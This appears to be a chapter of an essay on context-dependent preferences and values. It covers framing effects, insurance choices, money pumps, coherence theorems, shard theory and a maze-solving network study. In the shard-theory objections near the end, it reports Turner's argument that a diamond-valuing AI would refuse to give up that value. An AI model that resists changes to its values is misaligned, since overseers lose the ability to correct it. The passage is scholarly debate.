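Moral and legal judgments can be consistent within a category but inconsistent across categories. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) argue that when people judge a case in isolation, they compare it mainly with other cases of the same kind. They support this with an experiment on punitive damages, the sums courts add to punish a defendant, and on how much people would pay for public goods.

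For example, a juror who hears about a broken arm might compare it with other injuries and find it fairly minor, while another juror might compare a fraud with other frauds and find it outrageous. If both turn their reactions into dollars, the person who committed the fraud may have to pay more than the person who caused the injury, even if both jurors believe that hurting people is worse than taking their money. Each juror could rank both injuries and frauds sensibly, but putting the two rankings on one dollar scale creates the same problem as joining local utility functions with no common unit, discussed earlier.

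Seeing two options together can reverse a judgment. Ariely and colleagues describe a study by Christopher Hsee and others in which people rated political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. When each person saw only one candidate, the first got higher ratings, presumably because people couldn't tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who saw both preferred the second.

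A side-by-side judgment isn't necessarily a person's real view, because comparison is itself a context and may make some properties more noticeable than they deserve to be. For instance, a shopper comparing two televisions in a store may pay extra for a difference in picture quality that she would never notice at home. Sunstein and colleagues come close to treating the side-by-side judgment as the real view and the separate judgments as mistakes when they argue that people would reject the pattern of their own separate verdicts if they could see it whole. That seems right for the candidates, because the comparison supplies something the judges lacked.

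### Caution in insurance and investment

Insurance records show how people choose when their own money is at stake. A deductible is the part of each claim that the customer pays, and a lower deductible comes with a higher premium. A household with a 5% chance each year of a claim on its home, and the same chance of a claim on its car, would save an average of $12.50 a year on claims by lowering either deductible from $500 to $250. If the household pays $25 for this reduction on its home but refuses to pay $15 for it on its car, no single utility function of money fits both choices.

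Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?*, used households' actual choices of deductible to test whether each household had the same attitude to risk when insuring its home as when insuring its car. They assumed that households maximize expected utility and accurately judge their probability of a claim. Under these assumptions, they rejected the hypothesis that each household had a single attitude to risk. Many households were more averse to risk when insuring their homes than when insuring their cars.

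This result counts against a combination of assumptions, any of which could be wrong. A household that overestimates the chance of a burst pipe but not of a crash will buy too much home insurance, even if its attitude to risk is the same for both. Or the household might follow one stable rule other than expected utility, such as giving small probabilities too much weight everywhere. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) allow for such rules in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*. They assume that each household's preferences are stable across three kinds of insurance and use this to limit what those preferences could be, in a model that includes expected utility and several alternatives. An economist can therefore reject a single expected utility function without rejecting stable preferences.

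Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, tested whether people who took less risk than their colleagues in one domain also did so in others. This is a less demanding test than requiring the same attitude to risk everywhere. They studied employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, who made choices about five kinds of workplace insurance and about how to invest their retirement savings. They rejected the hypothesis that choices in different domains are unrelated, and found a substantial common component among the five kinds of insurance. The link between insurance and investment was considerably weaker. In a simplified model, up to 30% of employees made choices that might fit a single attitude to risk across all six domains.

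The two findings are compatible because the differences between people can be stable across domains even when each person's attitude to risk is not. Say Anna would pay up to $30 to lower her home insurance deductible and $20 to lower her car insurance deductible, while Ben would pay up to $20 and $12. If they face the same risks in both domains, Anna is consistently more cautious than Ben, but neither has a single attitude to risk, because both are more cautious about their homes. The same could be true of the official and her colleagues. If all her colleagues also spent four times as much per life in the clinic as on the roads, the one who spent the most per life on the roads would also spend the most in the clinic, and none of them would be globally coherent.

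Even how cautious people are relative to one another can change between contexts. *Different Contexts* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) compared households' choices of deductible for three kinds of property insurance with their choices of limit for two kinds of liability insurance. Households ranked similarly in caution across choices with stakes of the same magnitude, but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. A person's caution about losing $250 may therefore poorly predict her caution about losing $250,000.

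### If–then profiles

The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that the way a person's behaviour varies between situations can be a stable feature of that person. With Jack Wright, they observed children at a summer camp over several weeks and recorded how each child reacted to events such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. Two children could be equally aggressive on average, yet one might lash out when adults warned him and stay calm when other children teased him, while the other did the reverse. Each child's pattern tended to reappear from one set of occasions to another.

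Mischel and Shoda describe these profiles with if–then rules, such as "if an adult warns him, he lashes out". Such rules predict behaviour better than an average does, and their stability shows that the variation isn't just noise. But they don't show that a child's values change. A child who lashes out only at adults may, for example, want to avoid being ordered about all day, but only adults try to order him about. To tell whether his values change, we would need to know what he would give up in each situation to get the same outcome.

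### Constructed preferences or errors of measurement

There are two ways to interpret this variation. People may have stable preferences but report them with error, much as an imprecise scale gives slightly different readings for the same weight. In that case, there may be one utility function behind a person's inconsistent choices. Alternatively, people may often have no exact preference until someone asks, and construct one from whatever is in view. There may then be no fact about which utility function a person had before the question.

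Ariely and colleagues found that over nine rounds of pricing noises, the prices set by students with high and low anchors did not move closer together. If anchors only disturbed the reading of a stable value, practice should have helped the students recover it. The gap also persisted in auctions where small groups of students bid to listen to a noise for money. Those with a 10-cent anchor asked for an average of 67 cents for a minute of it, and those with a one-dollar anchor asked for $2.11. Bids converged within each group, but groups with different anchors stayed apart, probably because the students were learning from people who had seen the same anchor.

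Ariely and colleagues tested whether people treat an anchor as information about a fair price. They played three different noises to each student, pairing them with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three numbers, so the order should not have mattered to someone using the anchors only as information. But students who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and those who started at 90 cents asked for 63.

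People sometimes have no settled sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec) reports three studies in which this happened.

Yet people can't construct their preferences from nothing each time. The students agreed about which wine was better, their ranking of annoyances didn't depend on the anchor, and Alcoa employees who were cautious about one kind of insurance tended to be cautious about others. People in these studies seem to start with rough preferences and work out exact trade-offs when asked for a number. If so, both accounts are partly right, but a precise utility function fitted to someone's answers is more exact than the preferences they started with.

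### Whether a framing effect can be rational

Most decision theorists accept description invariance, the principle that describing the same options differently should never change a choice. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) calls it one of the least controversial principles in the theory of rational choice. Tversky and Kahneman compare choosing between options to judging the heights of two mountains. The nearer mountain may look taller, but a careful observer knows that their heights don't change as she walks.

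The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez disagrees. In his book *Frame It Again* (2020), he argues that it can be rational to value the same thing differently under two descriptions, even when we know they describe the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

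Bermúdez argues that each description draws attention to real reasons that the other hides. "Following Artemis's will" brings out Agamemnon's duties as a commander, and "murdering his daughter" brings out his duties as a father. If he used only one description, his preferences would be consistent, but he would understand his situation less well. The disease problem is different because "200 saved" and "400 dead" don't point to separate duties or relationships.

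Defenders of invariance can accept almost all of this. They can agree that Agamemnon should look at his choice in both ways, and still hold that he must then weigh all the reasons against each other. He can think of the act as killing his daughter on a goddess's orders so that the fleet can sail. Bermúdez could reply that a longer description doesn't make anyone feel the force of both sets of reasons at once. That is plausible as psychology, but it supports using several frames while deliberating more than keeping two opposite rankings afterwards. If Agamemnon can't weigh duty against love, it seems more accurate to say that he has no preference between the two options than that he has both preferences.

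Invariance, however, requires only that his answer be the same under both descriptions, so he could satisfy it by giving up either preference. Likewise, if the official decides to treat lives in her two jobs alike, any shared ceiling from $2 million to $8 million would satisfy the principle.

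## What inconsistency across contexts costs

The official wastes money as long as she uses a different ceiling in each of her two jobs. Suppose she considers a road scheme that saves one life for $3 million and a clinic scheme that saves one life for $7 million. Her ceiling is $2 million per life for roads and $8 million for clinics, so she declines the road scheme and funds the clinic one. The reverse choice would also have saved one life, for $4 million less.

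The reverse choices score higher on both of her local utility functions. On the roads formula, 2*L* − *M*, her choices score −5 and the reverse score −1. On the clinic formula, 8*L* − *M*, the scores are 1 and 5. Her pair of choices is *dominated*, meaning an available alternative is better by her own standards, whatever happens.

The same thing can happen with any two goods. If an agent will pay up to *p* for something in one context and up to *q* in another, where *q* is larger, it will turn down offers between *p* and *q* in the first context and accept them in the second. Swapping an accepted offer for a declined one can save nearly *q* − *p* per unit. This can happen without anyone cheating the agent, even if the firms that build the crossing and the scanner charge everyone the same fair price.

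The argument assumes that money can move between the contexts. If the law fixes the official's two budgets and requires her to spend each on its own kind of scheme, different ceilings may be right. A small roads budget might run out after she has funded every scheme that costs up to $2 million per life, while a large clinic budget covers schemes that cost up to $8 million per life. She would then be saving as many lives as each budget allows, and whoever divided the money would be responsible for the waste.

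### One price for everything

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky makes the reallocation argument with the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. His options include a dialysis machine that saves three lives for $100,000 and a liver transplant that saves one for $1 million. If he pays $1 million to save one life and declines an option that costs $500,000 per life, he could save more people by moving the money. Once no such move is left, every option he has taken costs less per life than every option he has declined, so he acts as if a life had a fixed price, even though he doesn't care about money.

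The price may not be unique. If Robert takes every option below $500,000 per life and declines every option above $600,000, and there are none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe him equally well. He may also never think of a price, and just move money around until he can't see how to save more people. Large options are an exception. He has to decline a scheme that saves 100,000 people for $200 million because he can't afford it, even though it costs only $2,000 per life.

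Robert might not value all lives equally. If he values a ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds, saving fewer people can be better by his own standards. But he can still waste lives if he uses a different rate from one decision to the next. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, which is three fewer apples than she started with, so she is worse off however much she likes oranges.

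The official may have a similar defence. If she thinks a clinic life is worth four road lives, funding the $7 million scheme instead of the $3 million one was not a mistake. But suppose she also sits on an ambulance committee, where she counts all lives equally. The committee moves an ambulance from the clinic to the roads, where it will save two lives instead of one. She also declines crash barriers that would save two lives on the roads for $6 million, and buys a scanner that saves one life in the clinic for $7 million. If she had left the ambulance where it was, bought the barriers and declined the scanner, she would have saved just as many people in each place for $1 million less. So treating the lives as different goods is a defence only if she trades them at the same rate in every context.

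In *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the American think tank NCPA, Tammy Tengs estimated what the United States loses by paying uneven prices per year of life saved. She and John Graham had studied 185 ways of preventing early deaths, which together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. They calculated that the same money could save about 1.23 million years if it went to the most cost-effective measures. For example, screening black newborns for sickle cell disease and treating it cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. Moving $45,000 from the plants to screening would add 192 years of life, compared with the roughly three days that sum saves at the plants.

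Tengs and Graham put the total loss at 60,200 lives a year, but this figure is doubtful. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, points out that the Environmental Protection Agency had put into effect only 11 of the study's 90 environmental measures. Tengs said that she and Graham had assumed that only 20 of the 185 measures were not implemented at all, so they must have treated at least 59 of the unimplemented environmental measures as at least partly in force. Their estimate therefore relies on redirecting money that nobody was spending. The study also includes some measures more than once, such as the phosphorus controls, which appear five times.

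Heinzerling also objects to how Tengs and Graham measured benefits. They ignored nonfatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems, and they discounted future years of life by 5% a year, which makes preventing cancers that take decades to develop look like poor value. The official's defence applies here too, since some of the difference in price may reflect differences in what the money buys. The United States also isn't a single agent, because the 185 measures depended on regulators, doctors and private citizens who never agreed on a common aim. The estimate therefore shows how much money uneven prices might waste, but not that anyone's preferences are inconsistent.

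### Gambles considered one at a time

The official loses money by paying different prices for lives. People can lose money in the same way when their attitude to risk changes from one decision to another. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to look at two decisions and then make both. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. With hypothetical stakes of this size, 73% of people chose the sure gain and the risky loss.

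Both choices seem sensible when we consider them separately. They also follow from the square-root values that we used for the disease problem. The sure gain is worth 15.5 and the risky one 7.9, while the sure loss is worth −27.4 and the risky one −23.7. But adding up the two decisions gives these results:

| Pair of choices | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | gain $240 | lose $760 |
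| Risky gain and sure loss | gain $250 | lose $750 |

The pair that most people rejected is the same as the popular pair with an extra $10. The two gambles depend on separate draws, so someone who chose the popular pair might still end up richer than they would have with the other. However, the popular pair never gives a better chance of finishing above any given amount, and for some amounts gives a worse one. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance, and it means that nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose the popular pair.

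People who make each decision without regard to the others are *narrow bracketers*. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that almost every narrow bracketer would choose a dominated pair in some situation. Their proof uses the *risk premium*, a gamble's average payout minus the sure amount the person finds equally good.

Suppose Carla finds an even chance of $0 or $100 exactly as good as $40, so her risk premium is $10. If we add $1,000 to both prizes, she worries less about the difference and finds the gamble exactly as good as $1,048, so her risk premium falls to $2. We offer her $41 in place of the small gamble, which she accepts, and $1,047 in place of the large gamble, which she declines. She ends up with an even chance of $1,041 or $1,141. If she had kept the small gamble and taken the $1,047, she would have had an even chance of $1,047 or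 $1,147, which is $6 better.

The same construction works whenever adding a fixed sum to every prize changes a person's risk premium, and it can cost them any amount up to the size of the change. Rabin and Weizsäcker assume that the person can rank all gambles, always prefers more money, and finds some sure amount as good as each gamble, and that the gambles are independent. The person doesn't have to maximize expected utility. People are safe from this loss only if their risk premium never changes, a pattern called constant absolute risk aversion. An expected utility maximizer with this pattern might have the utility function *u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−*rx*), where *x* is money and *r* is positive. Economists widely agree that this pattern isn't the best description of how people treat risk.

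Rabin and Weizsäcker also study agents that give some weight to the combined result of their decisions and some to each decision separately. If such an agent has a smooth utility function without constant absolute risk aversion, even a tiny weight on the separate decisions leads to a dominated choice for some pair of gambles. They don't estimate how often such pairs come up in ordinary life, or how much the dominated choices cost.

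Rabin and Weizsäcker's narrow bracketer has one attitude to risk and applies it to one decision at a time. An agent whose attitude changes with the context is worse off, because it can pay more without reducing its risk even if it has constant absolute risk aversion within each context. The household in the earlier insurance example paid $25 for a lower deductible on its home but refused to pay $15 for the same reduction on its car. Lowering the car deductible instead would have left the household with the same overall risk and saved it $10 a year.

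Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the two gambles with real money at University College London, with a sure gain of £2.40 in place of $240 and the other sums scaled down similarly. Of 53 participants, 28% chose the dominated pair. Another 45 people chose directly among the four possible combinations, and none picked the dominated one. In a survey of American adults with hypothetical sums in the hundreds of dollars, 66% chose the dominated pair when they saw two decisions, and 6% chose it when they saw the four combinations. This strongly suggests that most people made the mistake because they considered the decisions separately.

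In another problem in the survey, people chose between nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and also between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. About half refused the first gamble and accepted the second, which costs $50 on average compared with doing the opposite. When the survey showed people the four combinations, 29% still chose the dominated one. Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they have no good explanation for this.

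### What a money pump across contexts needs

Each of these losses happens once per pair of decisions, but a money pump would have to make the agent lose repeatedly. Suppose an ambulance saves one life a year wherever it is stationed, and the official's ceilings are also the lowest prices at which she would give up a life-saving service. A dealer visits her at the roads office, which owns the ambulance, and offers $3 million for it. She values a life on the roads at $2 million, so she sells. The dealer then offers to sell her the ambulance for $7 million when she is at the clinic, and she buys it because she values a life there at $8 million. The city has its ambulance back but is $4 million poorer. If a city rule returns all ambulances to the roads office each January, the dealer can do this every year.

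The dealer's scheme works only under several conditions. The ambulance and the money must be useful in both jobs. Something must bring the official from the roads office to the clinic between the trades, and something must return the ambulance to the roads office so that the trades can repeat. The official must not remember earlier trades or foresee later ones.

If the clinic can't use the ambulance, the dealer can't sell it back to her. But she still declines road schemes at $3 million and funds clinic schemes at $7 million, so the city loses $4 million on each such pair. The loss disappears only if money can't move between the two jobs either, because then the city has no better arrangement.

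If the official never leaves the clinic, her roads ranking does her no harm, since she never acts on it. If she moves between offices but nobody arranges the trades, her losses depend on the prices she happens to be offered. In a market where anyone can buy or sell an ambulance for $5 million, she sells one at the roads office, buys one at the clinic for the same price, and loses only the fees and the time spent on paperwork. Bales notes that ordinary events can also lead an agent through a losing series of choices without an exploiter. He thinks this gives the agent a reason to avoid the series that are likely to arise naturally, but not every series that an enemy could design.

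If the ambulance stays at the clinic, the dealer can profit from it only once. The most the city can lose on it is therefore $6 million, the gap between the two prices.

The official could also stop the dealer by remembering that she sold the ambulance for $3 million and refusing to buy it back for $7 million. The city would then have $3 million and no ambulance. That is worse than where she started by the clinic formula but better by the roads formula, so her choice is not dominated.

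If the dealer knows at the roads office that she will later buy the ambulance back for $7 million, she keeps it, because selling it would mean losing $4 million. But by her roads ranking, selling for $3 million and never buying back is worth $1 million more than keeping the ambulance, so she may still pay, say, $500,000 for a binding rule that stops the clinic from buying ambulances. That is also a dominated choice, because she could have sold the ambulance and declined to buy it back without paying for a rule.

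### Whether avoiding loss requires expected utility

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated choices, although people often infer this from examples like these. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not mention dominated choices. Dutch book arguments show how an agent can accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they restrict its degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

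Thornley's main target is Completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It violates Completeness, so she can't be an expected utility maximizer. She also seems open to a money pump, since she might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer.

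But she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg with the dollar, she refuses to swap the album for the egg alone. Thornley shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. Agents without this knowledge may still lose money, but he would blame their ignorance rather than their preferences.

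The official doesn't quite fit this proof, because the policy would stop her from buying back the ambulance for $7 million even though her clinic ranking favours buying it. She fits if we say she prefers one thing to another only when both of her rankings agree. She then has a preferential gap between a life and any sum from $2 million to $8 million.

The policy would also change how she treats the two schemes at the start of this section. Suppose she knows that both are coming. If the road scheme comes first and she declines it, she can't later fund the clinic scheme, because she has turned down the same benefit at a lower price. If the clinic scheme comes first and she funds it, she has to fund the road scheme too, or she would be paying $7 million for what she could have had for $3 million. In either order, her decisions fit a single price per life, but that price is below $3 million in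 the first case and at least $7 million in the second. An agent can therefore avoid dominated choices without one fixed exchange rate, as long as each office knows what the other has turned down.

The essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* accepts that an agent whose choices depend on its past options might never fall for a money pump, but objects that such an agent isn't steering in a consistent direction. This is a fair criticism of an official who wants to save as many lives as possible, because the order in which schemes are offered doesn't change how many lives each one saves. It has less force against someone who has no view about how much money a life is worth, since she has no direction to depart from.

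Another reply is that critics have the wrong theorem in mind. A review of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* stresses that Yudkowsky never mentions the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The argument about Robert connects waste with the lack of a single price without relying on the four axioms. But it assumes that Robert cares only about how many people he saves, which gives him a complete ranking from the start. It also leaves out risk. People who consider the combined results of the two gambles, and prefer more money to less, will avoid the dominated pair even if they violate Independence and so don't maximize expected utility.

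Bales disagrees with Thornley about Completeness, and suspects that the money pump argument for it succeeds for predicting how AI systems will behave. But he doubts that even very capable systems would become immune to money pumps. An exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods involved. Someone in that position could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against those. Immunity also takes effort and computing power that could go towards something more useful. Company boards face intense competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences.

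His doubts about exploiters apply to the ambulance dealer but not to the two schemes, where the official wastes $4 million even if no one knows her preferences. His point about the effort consistency takes applies to both. Comparing every pair of 50 offices would take 1,225 comparisons, but a city could avoid most of these by giving every office the same price per life. The price may not need to be exact. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, compared 57 lifesaving programmes and found that, within a broad range, the dollar value of preventing a death usually made no difference to the policy conclusions. For smaller sums, consistency may not be worth the effort. The household with the mismatched deductibles would save only $10 a year by spending an evening reading insurance policies.

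## Accounts that tie values and beliefs to contexts

Keeping values consistent takes effort, but that doesn't explain why they would depend on context in the first place. According to shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, people learn their values in particular situations, and the values stay tied to situations of that kind. Philosophers have proposed a similar idea about beliefs, that a person can use a piece of information for one purpose but not for another.

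### How a baby comes to value juice

Pope and Turner use "value" for any influence on decisions that depends on context, so a weakness for doughnuts counts as a value. They assume that the brain's detailed wiring starts out mostly random and takes shape through learning. They also assume that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, adjusting when a prediction fails, and that it has a simple inborn reward system. This system strengthens the thoughts and routines that led to a reward, making them more likely in similar situations.

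If the brain learns most of its wiring, the concept of death has no fixed location in it, so genes can't connect that concept directly to fear. But genes could build a circuit that produces a reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar.

Suppose such a baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and take a sip. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the sip. At first these are reflexes tied to a cue, such as moving an arm towards a pouch in the middle of her view. She can do nothing about a pouch behind her, because she has no mental model of the room beyond what she sees.

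Meanwhile, she is building such a picture, which researchers call a world model, by predicting what she will see and feel. One day it represents some juice behind her, and she happens to turn round. Her old reflex makes her grab the juice, she drinks, and the reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab. Because her world model represented juice behind her when she turned, she becomes more likely to turn round when it does so again. After many episodes like this, her routines come to depend on concepts such as "juice behind me" as well as on what she can see.

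Planning develops in the same way. Her world model can already predict the results of her movements, so a routine like "if this movement would bring the pouch into view, make it" also leads to rewards. Pope and Turner call the collection of juice-related influences a *shard*. They estimate that most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a thermostat is, and they don't think of the juice shard as a small agent with its own world model.

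The baby also has shards for other things, such as the company of friendly adults. If she kept switching between the juice and an adult, she would get neither, so learning should favour settling on one plan. Pope and Turner describe the active shards as bidding for plans, meaning that when the juice shard is active, it raises the chance of plans that her world model predicts will end with her drinking juice.

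On this account, she comes to value juice rather than the reward itself, because the computations that came before the reward involved the concept of juice. As an adult, she might learn that a wire in her brain could activate the sugar circuit all day. Her world model would predict that she would drink less juice with the wire, so her juice shard would weigh against getting it. Pope and Turner accept that some people also develop shards for pleasant experiences themselves.

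They define a shard's context as the signals that reach it from the rest of the brain, so context includes thoughts as well as surroundings. The official with two jobs could therefore change context without leaving the clinic, if a phone call about a crossing made her think like a roads official.

### Biases and reflection

The philosopher Peter Singer pointed out that most people would ruin expensive shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, though few give the same sum to save a child far away. Pope and Turner attribute this to the rewards people have experienced. People mostly learn to care about children by making them smile face to face, so this care influences their decisions most when a child is in view. The same history could explain why the amount people will pay to protect children rises much more slowly than the number of children at risk.

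Shoppers who avoid the sweets aisle so as not to be tempted are a more telling case. Someone who maximized a fixed function of sweets, leisure and health would have no reason to avoid the aisle, because seeing the sweets wouldn't change their decision about whether to buy them. According to shard theory, seeing sweets strengthens one shard's influence, and other shards that can plan ahead steer the shopper away from the aisle. The framing effects described earlier would have a similar cause, since two wordings of a question could activate different shards.

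These explanations are weak evidence for Pope and Turner's theory, because a history of rewards is easy to invent for a bias we already know about. Pope and Turner reply that their theory rules some things out. For example, it gives no reason for people to become timid near tall sunflowers, because nothing in most people's past would have rewarded that. But hardly any rival theory predicts this timidity either. They also mention a pigeon experiment that seems to conflict with their explanation of why people stick with failing projects.

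The theory implies that people will struggle to write down their own utility function. Someone who decides that only joy matters can usually think of a case where maximizing joy seems wrong, because the new case activates influences that were inactive when she formed her view. Some shards also affect what people want their future values to be. For example, someone may want to lose a fear of spiders or a love of doughnuts. On this account, endorsing a value on reflection means that the influences active during reflection favour keeping it.

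### A network that looks for cheese

Turner later supervised a study of a much simpler learner, a neural network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*). The network has 3.5 million adjustable numbers. At each step it receives a picture of the maze and either moves one square or stays put. During training, reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. The network trained on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, with the cheese always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

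Mini and colleagues then tested the network with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Sometimes it went to the cheese, sometimes it ignored the cheese and headed for the top-right corner, and sometimes it reached neither. They analysed 5,239 mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time using three measurements: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The larger each of these was, the less likely the network was to go to the cheese.

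The researchers also examined the network's activity about halfway through, which consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels, whose positions correspond roughly to positions in the maze. They picked out by eye 11 channels with high values where the cheese was, then replaced the numbers in these channels with those the network produced for a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So these channels affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, although other features of the maze have some effect.

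Changing a single number in one channel was often enough to send the network past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for targets far from the usual route to the corner. Mini and colleagues measured the effect by removing the cheese and calculating the geometric mean probability of a correct step along the direct path to each target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, that mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, those averages imply a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of reaching the target without a wrong move. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

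Another kind of edit used the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar edit for the top-right corner drew the network there when added, but did not keep it away when subtracted. Subtracting the cheese edit while adding the corner edit produced both effects.

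### One ranking or several

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals that depend on context. However, an agent with one fixed ranking can also go to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Suppose an agent values cheese at 10 and the corner at 8, and loses 1 for each step it takes. It will choose cheese 3 steps away over a corner 5 steps away, and a corner 2 steps away over cheese 6 steps away. Only the distances differ between the two mazes, while the agent's values stay the same.

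An agent like this would choose based only on the number of steps to each destination. The network doesn't fit that description, because the number of steps from the fork to the corner did not by itself help predict its choice. The best single predictor was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right block, which does not directly affect the length of either route. An observer could still fit one utility function by assigning a higher value to cheese near the corner. But this would be like counting road lives and clinic lives as different outcomes, and it would make the claim that the network has one goal much less informative.

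Mini and colleagues also argue that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, because the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese matters even when the number of steps is the same. The evidence for this is weaker. Leaving that distance out lowers the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and the distance's reported effect changes direction when the model includes three more measurements. They compared 13 networks trained with corner blocks of different sizes and found no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

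The edits are better evidence that the network has separate parts for separate destinations, but they don't clearly change what it values. Subtracting the cheese edit usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and an edit made in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The edit therefore seems more likely to remove the information that there is cheese at a certain spot than to remove an interest in cheese.

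The experiment also tests only part of the baby's story. It supports the claim that reward can attach behaviour to cues that merely coincided with the goal in training, such as the corner. It did not test whether the network has a world model, makes plans or settles conflicts between plans, and the mazes did not require the network to reflect on its own goals. Because the experiment used one kind of task and one kind of reward, it could not show whether values from different parts of life stay separate.

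### Objections to shard theory

Many attitudes and biases, including political ones, are partly heritable, which seems to count against a theory that people learn their values from scratch. Turner replies that mathematical skill is heritable too, although evolution had little opportunity to build in mathematics. Genes could affect how fast a brain region learns or how it is first wired, and so make some values more likely without specifying any of them. This answers the general objection, but inborn drives still explain some cases more easily than past rewards do. For example, rats deprived of salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water, and hormones lead a new mother to groom her young straight away, though she has never done so before.

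Critics also complain that nobody has defined a shard precisely enough to find one. It is unclear how many neurons a shard contains, or whether neurons can move from one shard to another. Any large neural network learns to respond differently in different contexts, so saying that a network has shards may mean little more than saying that it learned something. The theory also has a gap between the baby's early reflexes and the later stage, where shards bargain with one another almost like rational agents. Turner has accepted that this gap is substantial.

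Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with risks from advanced AI, criticized Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds. Turner would reward the system near diamonds as it completed harder and harder tasks, from walking and mazes to chess. Soares objected that training on tasks requiring thought would also reward other things, such as understanding the world, and that the system might come to value glittering stones or being near diamonds.

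His deeper objection is that reflection could change what such a system values. Most people care about others too much to kill a hundred thousand of them one by one, but someone could still drop a bomb that kills as many. A person who notices this could decide to care more about distant victims or less about nearby ones, and we can't tell which from the strength of the original feelings. Soares therefore sees no reason to expect a system with many shards to end up maximizing diamonds.

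Turner replied that a system whose decisions mainly depend on diamonds would refuse to give up this value, because it would foresee that doing so leads to fewer diamonds. He did not mind if it also valued other things, since the different influences could divide resources, with one kind of comet going to diamonds and another to staples. But his argument assumes that the diamond shard controls decisions when the system reflects, which is part of what Soares doubts. Turner agreed that a shard has to be active during reflection as well as strong in everyday situations. Another participant suggested treating reflection as one more context that training can reward. This is consistent with the theory, but the outcome then depends on which habits of reflection training produces.

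As an account of people, the theory concentrates on learning from reward. Reward does attach motivation to cues. For example, circles in a colour that once earned people money later capture their attention. But people also learn by imitation and instruction, and they can direct their attention according to a plan. Someone on a diet may reach for her colleague's juice, remember both the diet and the colleague, and choose water. Pope and Turner acknowledge that their theory leaves out imitation, culture and moral argument. These might give people values that apply across many contexts from the start. But the prevalence of addiction suggests that conditioned desires often override deliberate plans, which is a problem for the prediction that shards capable of planning will take over.

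### Beliefs that depend on the purpose

The philosopher David Lewis reported in 1982 that he had once held three inconsistent beliefs about Princeton: Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, the railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. When asked which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. To get from either one to the other, he walks at right angles to the one he is leaving.

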